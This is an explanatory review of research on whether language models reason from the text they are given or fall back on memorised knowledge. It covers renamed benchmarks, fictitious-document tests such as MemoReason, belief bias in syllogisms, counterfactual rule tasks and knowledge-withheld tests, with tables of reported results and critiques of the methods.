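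In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Most models stayed near their original accuracy when only the names changed, but their accuracy fell more when the numbers changed. The new names were common, so this tested whether models had memorised particular problems, not how they cope with unfamiliar words. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

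Renaming had a more drastic effect on planning. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes changing "pickup" to "attack" and "unstack" to "feast" without changing the effects of each action. The new names make essentially no difference to a conventional planning program. *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved 4.3 per cent of 600 tasks with misleading names and 2 per cent with random strings, far below its performance with the ordinary names.

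*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) shows that newer models handle renaming better. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with obfuscated ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved most of its tasks after obfuscation. It often recognised the puzzle from its structure, for example identifying Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, with every symbol renamed. So renaming doesn't necessarily stop a model from using prior knowledge. Recognition can't fully explain the result, though, because Gemini lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks in the four domains it didn't recognise. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the obfuscated tasks, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

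Researchers have applied the same idea to linguistics puzzles. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes LingOly-TOO, a set of olympiad problems whose surface form has been altered to control for memorisation.

### MemoReason

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the template method to ordinary documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious variants of each document by replacing people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. This gave 1,200 factual items and 12,000 fictitious ones.

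Careless replacement would make the documents inconsistent. If a passage lists fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Dates must stay in order, and values such as a person's age must be realistic. Annotators wrote these constraints for each document, and a solver chose numbers that satisfied them. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the names, and web and Wikipedia searches checked that they didn't already exist. A country's name also had to match the adjective for its people. Annotators toned down phrases like "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the original person even with a new name. Claude also drafted the questions and answers, almost half of which needed human correction.

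Each document has four types of questions, with three of each type. Extractive questions ask for something the document states outright, arithmetic and temporal questions require calculations with numbers or dates, and inference questions require other kinds of reasoning. Within each type, the answer to one question changes when the names and numbers change, the answer to another stays the same, and the third can't be answered from the document, so the model should decline.

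Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. For each question, they subtracted the factual score from the average score on the ten variants. They bootstrapped whole documents to get confidence intervals. The table shows this difference in percentage points for questions whose answers change. An asterisk means the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

| Model | Arithmetic | Temporal | Inference | Extractive |
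|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | −1.4 | −15.6* | −7.4 | −9.3* |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | −4.0 | −3.7 | −15.7* | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −4.8* | −4.8* | −11.3* | −7.0* |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.9* | −4.6 | −8.1* | −4.2* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −4.7* | −7.4* | −11.8* | −7.8* |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −5.3* | −4.4* | −10.0* | −5.0* |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5* | −2.6 | −10.4* | −5.4* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6* | −1.9 |
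| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2* | −6.7* | −9.6* | −3.1 |

Every entry is negative, and inference questions usually show the largest drop, up to 15.7 points. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and temporal questions follow patterns that are common in training, while inference questions are more varied. Across all question types and answer classes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.67 to 92.30 per cent, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

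Where the right answer stayed the same, scores on reasoning questions changed by −6.0 to +1.5 points, and only three models showed a significant drop. The model reads the same invented document whether or not the right answer changes. If the unfamiliar text were the whole problem, scores on these questions should have suffered too, unless the questions are easier in some other way. The familiarity of the answer itself may matter.

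When a document doesn't contain the answer to a question, Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more likely to decline to answer if the names are invented, because the models have no memorized fact to fall back on. The evidence is thin, since five of the nine models did slightly worse with invented names on reasoning questions of this kind.

In six of the seven models tested with partial replacement, accuracy was lowest when 50 to 80 per cent of the names and numbers were replaced, and 0.42 to 0.87 points higher when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lowest accuracy, 91.88 per cent, came at 80 per cent replacement. Accuracy may dip because a partly changed document contains new claims about familiar people and places, which conflict with what the model learned in training. But the differences are small, and nobody has shown that they are more than noise.

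Written reasoning raised scores but didn't close the gap between factual and fictitious questions. OLMo-3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat its Instruct counterpart by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 on fictitious ones. The two models also differ in their later training, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. GPT-OSS 20B allows a cleaner comparison because users can set how much it reasons. Medium effort raised factual accuracy from 90.75 to 94.25 per cent and fictitious accuracy from 87.65 to 89.90, compared with low effort. High effort lowered both. Factual accuracy was 3.1 to 4.4 points higher than fictitious accuracy across the three settings.

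### Whether recall explains the drop

One error by OLMo-3 7B Instruct does not fit the simplest explanation, that models skip the document and recall the real answer. In one of the fictitious documents, a country called Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and its present political system was founded in 1949, and the model must work out how many years passed between them. The passage appears to come from the article on France, where the dates are 1944 and 1958. A model relying on recall would therefore answer 14 instead of 11, but OLMo-3 7B Instruct answered 9.

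Tighidet and colleagues measured the Shortcut Rate, which is how often a wrong answer to a fictitious question matched the real-world answer. On reasoning questions, it was between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. Familiar content helps these models, but they rarely fail by repeating the real-world answer.

A low rate isn't surprising when nothing about the name Velanthor suggests France. So the researchers also kept the real names, which could serve as reminders, and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate for the four models tested was still only 1.95 to 3.22 per cent.

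However, these percentages may understate recall. In the second experiment, the researchers averaged over questions and counted any question without a failure as zero, which lowers the figure most for models that seldom fail. The main results seem to use the same method, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 1.0 per cent would otherwise mean less than half an answer among its 41 extractive failures. If so, its 2.0 per cent on reasoning questions could correspond to almost a fifth of its failures in the most extreme case, where each matching question failed in all ten variants, but most failures would still need another explanation.

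### When invented names cost nothing

Other researchers have found no drop in some conditions. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to build two versions of a document collection, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Six models answered 1,200 questions that each required several facts. Gu and colleagues call the difference in score between the two versions the knowledge advantage gap.

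Without any documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on real names and almost 0 on invented ones. A gap remained when a search system had to find the documents, partly because the search worked worse with invented names. But when the prompt contained every document the question required, plus some irrelevant ones, the gap vanished or reversed. Gu and colleagues think that knowledge of the real names can distract a model from what the documents state.

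The contrast with MemoReason may come from how the two teams made their texts. In SynthWorlds, a language model wrote documents about the invented world and the researchers then put in the real names, so neither version was in models' training data. MemoReason's factual passages are famous Wikipedia introductions. Models may do better on them because the passages themselves, and not just the names, were in their training data. Rewording the factual passages before the comparison would test this.

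*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested ten models on logic tasks in English and in a version that uses nonsense words from Lewis Carroll. "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". When the models had to pick which of six conclusions followed from a few premises, they averaged 83.0 per cent in English and 84.4 per cent in the nonsense version. When they had to translate sentences into logical notation, they averaged 70.7 and 69.2 per cent respectively. No model's scores in the two versions differed by more than 6.7 points on either task.

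So strange words don't necessarily get in the way of inference. But the models had little to gain from English here, since knowledge of the world doesn't help much with arbitrary sentences about donkeys chasing humans. The nonsense vocabulary was also small, with three names and thirteen predicates, and a model trained on a large body of English text would already have seen Carroll's words. A model could also score equally in the two languages while processing them differently, and examining that requires interventions on its hidden states.

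### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented the rules as well as the words. They gave five models descriptions of made-up languages without any examples, so the prompts contained no worked cases to copy by analogy, the possibility that Hahn and Chater raised. They collected 50 outputs per model for each task. They also searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

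One group of tasks checked whether models just repeat what they have read. One prompt listed rare letter pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of letter pairs that came from the list was 0.2 per cent with the first prompt and 57 per cent with the second. A Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions showed no reliable difference.

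In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs, although verbs that appear together in English are normally related.

The third group consisted of translations that followed about fifteen or more rules. One rule swaps the past, present and future endings between two invented systems, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. All five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. Results fell sharply in a harder task whose answers used numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, median similarity was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for Llama and OLMo. Qwen occasionally produced an exact answer.

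Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can't fully explain the models' behaviour. The contrast between mentioning letter pairs and using them supports this well, because both prompts contained the same list. But the study doesn't measure how much unfamiliarity lowers performance, because most of the tasks have no matching version with familiar content. The hardest translation task also had more rules, so its strange symbols may not be the only reason for the poor results.

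### What else changes with the names

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common name like Paris is often a single token, while an invented one like Velanthor is likely to become several, so the model has a longer text to process and more pieces to reproduce in the right order. Zimmerman and colleagues noticed that the languages whose sample answers broke into the most pieces were roughly the ones that were hardest for models. One control is to choose a replacement with the same number of tokens as the original name, as in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026).

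Giving an invented name the same number of tokens as the original doesn't make it equally common. A third version with real but obscure names, such as the okapi in place of the whale, would help separate the effect of rare names from that of invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues looked for an effect of rarity by counting how often the original names occurred in OLMo-3 7B Think's training data. If heavy exposure helps, documents with frequent names should show larger drops when the names are replaced. The correlation was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.03, so they found no clear relationship. However, an average over all the names in a document is a crude measure.

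A new name can also mislead a model, as when the action of lifting a block is called "attack". *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes training one language model to find names that mislead another. Using several sets of names for each item, as MemoReason does, keeps one poor choice of names from determining the result.

When a test changes numbers as well as names, the effect of each needs to be measured separately. Tighidet and colleagues did this with three models on the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. OLMo-3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and a negligible 0.6 when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5 35B lost a significant 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed, but its 1.7-point loss when only the names changed was not significant. OLMo-3 7B Think showed no significant drop from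 either change. A drop after full replacement is therefore not always caused by the new names.

Extractive questions control for reading difficulty, since the model only has to find and repeat something in the text. GPT-OSS 120B lost 7.8 points on them and 4.7 on arithmetic, so its arithmetic drop is no evidence of a problem with reasoning. The evidence is stronger for inference questions. In eight of the nine models, scores fell about 4 to 11 points more on inference questions than on extractive ones, though Tighidet and colleagues give no confidence intervals for that difference.

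## Stating rules that contradict what the model has learned

Wrong answers to questions about real things can be more informative than wrong answers about invented ones. If a question about whether whales have belly buttons states that the whale is a fish, the text and the model's training lead to opposite answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. A wrong answer about the invented country Velanthor rarely shows where it came from, because the model has no stored facts about Velanthor that it could have used instead of the text.

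One wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake, so researchers compare items in which the text contradicts the model's prior belief with equally difficult items in which the two agree. If errors are much more common when the text and prior belief disagree, prior belief is the likely cause.

### Four kinds of syllogism

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the premises entail the conclusion, and the conclusion is believable if it fits what people know about the world. Either property can occur without the other, which gives four kinds of item. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

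| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. The argument about roses fails for the same reason as the one about mice, since things other than flowers need water, but its true conclusion makes the fault easy to miss.

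An item is congruent when logic and belief point to the same verdict, as with the robins and the mice. It is incongruent when they point to different verdicts, as with the whales and the roses. The usual measure of the content effect, or belief bias, is

gap = accuracy on congruent items − accuracy on incongruent items

The gap would be 0 for a model whose answers depended only on validity, and 100 percentage points for one whose answers depended only on believability, because it would get every congruent item right and every incongruent item wrong.

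### From people to language models

Psychologists developed this design to study people. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but that tendency was weaker.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the design to language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new items so that the models couldn't have memorised them, and in a later version of the study they gave the same items to several hundred people. The five models included GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

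The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models did well, and the content had no significant effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief supported the logic, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed. The smaller PaLM 2 and an older model, Chinchilla, judged arguments mostly by content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models usually recognised valid arguments but also accepted some invalid ones.

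Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for this bias but don't decide between them. Models may copy mistakes that people make in the training texts. Or they may learn the bias for themselves, because most of what people write is believable, and a model that expects believable conclusions will predict that text better.

### How large the gap is in newer models

Poddar and colleagues measured the gap in 14 more recent models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises reversed and one with both changes. The models judged all 160 under four prompt styles and three levels of randomness. The mean gap was 10.8 points. Two models had negative gaps, and the rest ranged from about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B to 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. More accurate models tended to have smaller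 gaps.

These figures need careful reading because the four kinds of item were not equally common. Nonsense conclusions counted as unbelievable, which left only 38 items with believable ones. The published totals imply that the set contained 18 valid and 20 invalid items with believable conclusions, and 58 valid and 64 invalid items with unbelievable or nonsense ones. A program that answered "invalid" every time, without using any beliefs, would be right on 64 of the 82 congruent items and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones, a gap of 52 percentage points.

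It is possible to estimate how much of each model's gap could arise this way. Let r be the share of valid arguments that a model accepts and s the share of invalid arguments that it rejects. If content made no difference to either, the gap would be

(18r + 64s)/82 − (58r + 20s)/78

The next table compares this figure with the reported gap for eight of the models. The values of s and the last column are calculated from the accuracy statistics that Poddar and colleagues published.

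| Model | Valid accepted, r (%) | Invalid rejected, s (%) | Reported gap | Gap if content made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 98.0 | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 90.8 | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 42.8 | 99.7 | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 91.1 | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 94.5 | 97.4 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1 | 100.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
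| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 100.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | 46.1 | −13.7 | −24.6 |

So the largest gap in the study mostly reflects a model that labels nearly every argument invalid. The published figures imply that Llama 3.2 3B accepted at most about 27 per cent of valid arguments even when their conclusions were believable. Qwen3-Next Thinking shows no sign of belief bias. Gemma has a bias of about 11 points, but its gap is negative because it accepts too many arguments. The last column would average about 7 points across all 14 models, which is most of the reported 10.8. That average probably understates the effect of belief on ordinary sentences, since half the items were nonsense and belief could not affect the answers to them.

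A 2026 competition at SemEval, a yearly workshop on evaluating language systems, handled the problem better. Its 960 syllogisms were balanced across the four kinds, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), and it split the content effect into two measures. One compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. The other compares plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity. A system that always answered "invalid" would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, so the second measure picks out the influence of belief. Their average is the total content effect, C, and the final score is

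accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + C))

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.34 per cent accuracy with a total content effect of 2.15, which gives a score of 44.86, so even a small content effect more than halves the score. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 by reducing each argument to its bare form and checking it against a list of the 24 valid ones. A list that short is easy to memorise, so a model with no content effect may only have learned which forms are valid.

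### Altering the conditions of a familiar task

Syllogisms test one narrow kind of inference. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) extended conflicts of this kind to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. They kept each procedure the same but changed a condition that people normally take for granted. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In others, they wrote programs in a language like Python, except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, or judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

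When a stated rule conflicts with what a model has learned, the model's answer can show whether it followed the rule. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10. In base 9, the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so the sum ends in 3 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 83. A model that answers 82 has probably used base 10, while one that answers 73 has probably used base 9 but failed to carry.

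A model might also fail because it didn't understand what "base 9" meant. Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the altered condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, so a model that answers 19 has not understood the condition. For the logic task, they rewrote premises by hand to contradict common sense, then showed the model the original and rewritten versions and asked which was true.

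GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, usually passed the checks but still did substantially worse under the altered conditions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Written reasoning generally helped, as did up to 16 worked examples of addition, but neither closed the gap. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10. The models still beat chance on most tasks under the altered conditions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

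They also looked at logic problems in their original form, most of which agree with common sense. They asked each model to rate which premises and conclusions were true, then checked whether these ratings predicted its mistakes. The models were right more often when they had rated the premises as true, and when the correct verdict matched their rating of the conclusion. The congruence effect therefore also appears when it is measured against each model's own ratings instead of the experimenter's beliefs.

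It is hard to guarantee that the altered version of a task is only as difficult as the familiar one. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician transposing a melody may first recall it in the usual key, which adds a step. Tighidet and colleagues raise a similar problem with tests that rewrite whole passages, because rewriting can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer.

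### Redefined operators and movable rules

Those models date from 2023. Later studies have found some of the same failures in newer systems, but less often on simple items. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short problems about logic and circuits to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the problems redefined a familiar symbol. One redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as A + B, which means "A or B". The models then had to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". The answer is B under the usual meaning, but under the stated one the expression becomes "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude applied the new definition.

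On problems with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7 per cent and Gemini scored 71.4. Those percentages match six and five right answers out of seven, with one response per problem, which is too small a sample to rank the models. Still, the results show that strong models sometimes revert to a familiar meaning even when the new definition is one line long.

Rules can also conflict with everyday associations. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, rules such as "wall is stop" are spelled out in word blocks on the board, and the player changes the rules by moving the blocks. If the rule becomes "wall is you", the player controls the wall. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 levels whose rules match common sense with 45 whose rules violate it.

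| Player | Ordinary rules, levels solved (%) | Conflicting rules, levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71.1 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing moves | 57.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, writing a program | 62.2 | 53.3 |

People lost 13 points on the conflicting levels, so those levels may be somewhat harder in themselves, but Gemini lost 49. Gemini still lost 40 points when it wrote a program to solve the level, though writing one may help because a variable named "wall" doesn't have to behave like a wall.

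Xu and colleagues also tested the choice of a single move, which requires much less planning. They took the probability a model gave to the move that fits the rules and subtracted the probability it gave to the move that fits the usual associations. For Llama 3 70B, the result was −0.18 when the rules were in plain English, lower than for the 8B version, but +0.29 when the rules were in code. The larger model could evidently use the rule, but the ordinary wording triggered its usual associations. The syllogism results show that larger models are not worse in general.

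Open-ended questions give models even more room to fall back on what is true in the real world. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Among answers that scored below 60 out of 100, the share that departed from the premise was 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, 30.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If higher-scoring answers mostly kept to the premise, the rates across all answers must be lower. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.5 because the two models are from the same family.

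### When a model has reason to doubt the premise

A model that answers from prior belief may still have reasoned. It may have rejected the premise as false, silently corrected it as a typing error, or interpreted the question as being about the real world. Outside a test, any of these can be sensible, since a user who writes that water boils at 50 degrees has probably made a mistake.

The four-cell design provides a partial answer. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "All mammals walk" in the whale syllogism, because true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The invalid argument about roses has only true premises, so a model that accepts it can't be reacting to a false one. Doubt about premises can therefore explain why a model rejects valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but not why it accepts invalid arguments with believable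 ones. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, accepting these invalid arguments was the main error. Experimenters should report the two errors separately, because the overall gap combines them.

Instructions can remove some of the ambiguity. Poddar and colleagues told the models to call a syllogism "correct" if the conclusion follows from the premises. The explanation helps, but many people would use "correct" to mean "true", so "follows" and "does not follow" would be safer labels. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger instruction, to reason step by step and ignore the meaning, realism or plausibility of the statements. The models' written reasoning still often justified the believable verdict. After such an instruction, a misunderstanding of the task is a less convincing explanation for this result, though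 a model can also fail to follow the instruction.

Two problems from Thota and colleagues show why the wording matters. One defined a NAND gate, which normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, as a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected the definition, and the graders marked this wrong. In the other, models had to assume that "A or not A" is false, which is impossible in ordinary logic, and the graders marked Gemini wrong for working with the premise instead of rejecting it. The cases differ because the first only redefines a name, while the second requires a contradiction to be true. A model still has to work out which kind of premise it has been given, and wording such as "for this problem only, NAND means the following" would make that clearer.

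Comprehension checks test whether the model processed the altered rule at all. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results when the stated rule and prior belief lead to different answers.

| Check on the rule | Main question | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Answer the rule requires | The model used the rule, or a shortcut that gives the same answer |
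| Passed | Answer from prior belief | The model can report the rule but did not carry it through |
| Passed | Some other wrong answer | The model tried to use the rule and made a mistake |
| Failed | Answer from prior belief | The model misread, doubted or ignored the rule, and the item says little about its ability to infer |

A check that the model understands a stated rule is useful only if it is much easier than the main question, and choosing one takes judgment. A model that passes the check may still fail to apply the rule elsewhere. In one of Wu and colleagues' drawing tasks, GPT-4 had to write code for an upside-down or rotated picture and, as a check, add a line along what would normally be the top. It often placed the line correctly but drew the object, such as a house or a penguin, in its normal orientation.

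## Leaving out a fact that the model must supply from memory

The original whale question states the rule about mammals but leaves the model to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal. An experimenter can test whether a model supplies missing facts by writing a complete question, deleting one fact that the model probably knows, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

Talmor and colleagues introduced this test in 2020. They mainly tested RoBERTa, which is far smaller than today's models, after fine-tuning it on items much like the test items. The results therefore show what RoBERTa could learn to do, not how a current chatbot behaves without such training.

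### Building an item

A program picks a category fact and a property rule from two databases of everyday knowledge, ConceptNet and WordNet. It derives a hypothesis from the fact and the rule, in this case "A whale has a belly button", and then adds four distractors.

| Statement | Purpose | Kept when the category fact is withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| A whale is a mammal. | Category fact | No |
| A mammal has a belly button. | Property rule | Yes |
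| A fish does not have a belly button. | Distractor rule with the opposite verdict | Yes |
| A whale is not a fish. | Distractor category fact | No |
| Some other statement about whales | Distractor that shares the subject | Yes |
| Some other statement about belly buttons | Distractor that shares the property | Yes |

For a false item, the program finds a member of the other class, such as a salmon, and the hypothesis becomes "A salmon has a belly button". Every full item thus has one rule for a class that has the property and one for a class that lacks it, and the model must infer which rule applies. The 1,289 test items use different subjects and objects from the 30,906 training items.

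"A whale is not a fish" has to be removed along with the category fact, because otherwise the model could find the answer by elimination. The program made the same deletions in half of the training items. Without these deletions in training, RoBERTa learned to answer "false" whenever the category fact was missing. That answer would be correct in RuleTaker, where anything unproven counts as false. Training with the deletions therefore also taught the model that it was allowed to use outside knowledge.

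### The three conditions

RoBERTa scored 65.2 per cent without the relevant statements, 88.8 per cent with the category fact withheld, and 99.7 per cent with everything stated. The share of the gap that it closed from memory is

(88.8 − 65.2) / (99.7 − 65.2) = 23.6 / 34.5 ≈ 68 per cent

Talmor and colleagues don't report this share. It is calculated from their scores and depends on the baseline. The items used for the 65.2 figure still contained distractors. RoBERTa scored 66.7 when given only the hypothesis, and a copy trained only on hypotheses scored 69.7. Using 69.7 as the baseline would lower the share to 64 per cent.

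The next table gives the same calculation for their other tests.

| Model and test | Relevant statements removed | Fact withheld | Everything stated | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, categories | 65.2 | 88.8 | 99.7 | 68% |
| RoBERTa, parts and wholes | 70.8 | 86.9 | 99.4 | 56% |
| RoBERTa, invented properties | 52.3 | 79.2 | 99.0 | 58% |
| RoBERTa trained on other data, categories | 65.4 | 79.1 | 98.4 | 42% |
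| ESIM, categories | 61.3 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 80% |

The part-whole items use a different inference: if a hand has cells and a cell has atoms, then a hand has atoms. RoBERTa was not trained on such items, so it seems that either what it learned from categories carried over or it already had some of this ability from pre-training.

The "other data" in the fourth row are RuleTaker, which trains a model to use stated rules, and a set of everyday yes-or-no questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?", which train it to draw on its own knowledge. Neither dataset requires both skills at once, yet the model gained almost 14 points when it had the rules but not the category facts. This is good evidence that the ability to combine the two skills doesn't come only from the program that generated the items.

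ESIM is an older network with no language-model pre-training. It started from GloVe, a list of word vectors, which are sets of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Its 80 per cent looks high only because it scored poorly when everything was stated. But its 76.1 per cent with the fact withheld suggests that information about which words have similar uses is enough to answer many of these items.

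### Checking the model's beliefs

If RoBERTa supplies the missing fact from memory, it should answer incorrectly when the fact it has stored is wrong. To test this, Talmor and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model each withheld category statement on its own as a hypothesis, such as "A whale is a mammal" or "A whale is a fish". They called its answers to these statements "beliefs" and grouped the items by whether those beliefs were correct.

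| Beliefs the item needs | Accuracy, real properties (%) | Accuracy, invented properties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every one right | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| A mixture of right and wrong | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Every one wrong | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| All items | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| All items, after stating the facts it had wrong | 98.3 | 94.1 |

The 13 per cent is the most informative result, because guessing would have given about 50 per cent. A model that classifies whales as fish and applies the rules correctly will reach the false conclusion that whales have no belly button. Hahn and Chater proposed looking for such predictable mistakes in people.

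However, that number is based on few items. If each item needs two beliefs and 17 per cent of all beliefs were wrong, as the published figures suggest, both were wrong in about 3 per cent of items, or roughly 40 of the 1,289.

Stating the correct facts wherever the model had them wrong raised total accuracy from 88.8 to 98.3 per cent. So most of the errors came from missing knowledge, and the model could apply the rule once it had the fact.

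There is another possible explanation for the pattern in real items. A model with mistaken ideas about an animal's class may also have mistaken ideas about its body, and might judge the hypothesis directly without using the rule. The invented properties exclude this. In one item the hypothesis is "Toucan is a group-1", and the text includes the rule that anything that often has a wing as a part is a group-1. The model must supply the fact that toucans have wings, while several other rules mention materials, shells or size. Pre-training can't have taught it whether a toucan is a group-1, and its score without the relevant text was close to chance. Accuracy still followed its beliefs. (The overall score for invented properties with the facts withheld is 76.9 per cent in the main results and 79.2 in the supplement.)

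### Counting partly from memory

Another experiment left some members of a group out of the text. For example, RoBERTa might be given the number of Beatles, four, and the names of two, then have to judge whether Ringo Starr or Mick Jagger was a member. When the text listed four members, any claim that someone else belonged had to be false, and RoBERTa was right 99.7 per cent of the time. It did so even when some of the people listed were not real members, so it was counting the sentences about the group without checking them against its stored knowledge.

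When the list was incomplete, accuracy was 64.1 per cent with the hypothesis alone, 73 per cent with the text, and 64.4 per cent when the text left out the sentence giving the total. Talmor and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combines listed and remembered members to reach the total. The drop could also come from an unfamiliar format, since the training items always stated a total. Another result supports their reading, though. When the text named a quarter of the members, accuracy was 5.5 points higher if those were the members with the lowest model confidence rather than the highest, so a stated fact helped more when the model was less able to supply it from memory.

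### Whether the reasoning is systematic

Talmor and colleagues conclude that the model uses its knowledge systematically, meaning that it reliably draws the inference when it has the premises. The belief check shows that the model's answers are related to its knowledge of categories, but not that it first concludes "a whale is a mammal" and then applies the rule for mammals. Similar representations of whales and mammals could make the model both accept the category statement and favour the mammal rule over the fish rule, in which case the two answers would agree because they have a common cause.

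The generator also produces items that a model can often answer without reading the question. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, trained a model on these items with the hypothesis removed. It still got about 94 per cent right when the text stated everything and 69 per cent when the text withheld the category facts. The text always revolves around one subject and one property, so a model that reads "a whale is a mammal" and "a mammal has a belly button" can guess what the hidden hypothesis is and that it is true. Some of the 94 per cent may therefore come from inference, even without the question.

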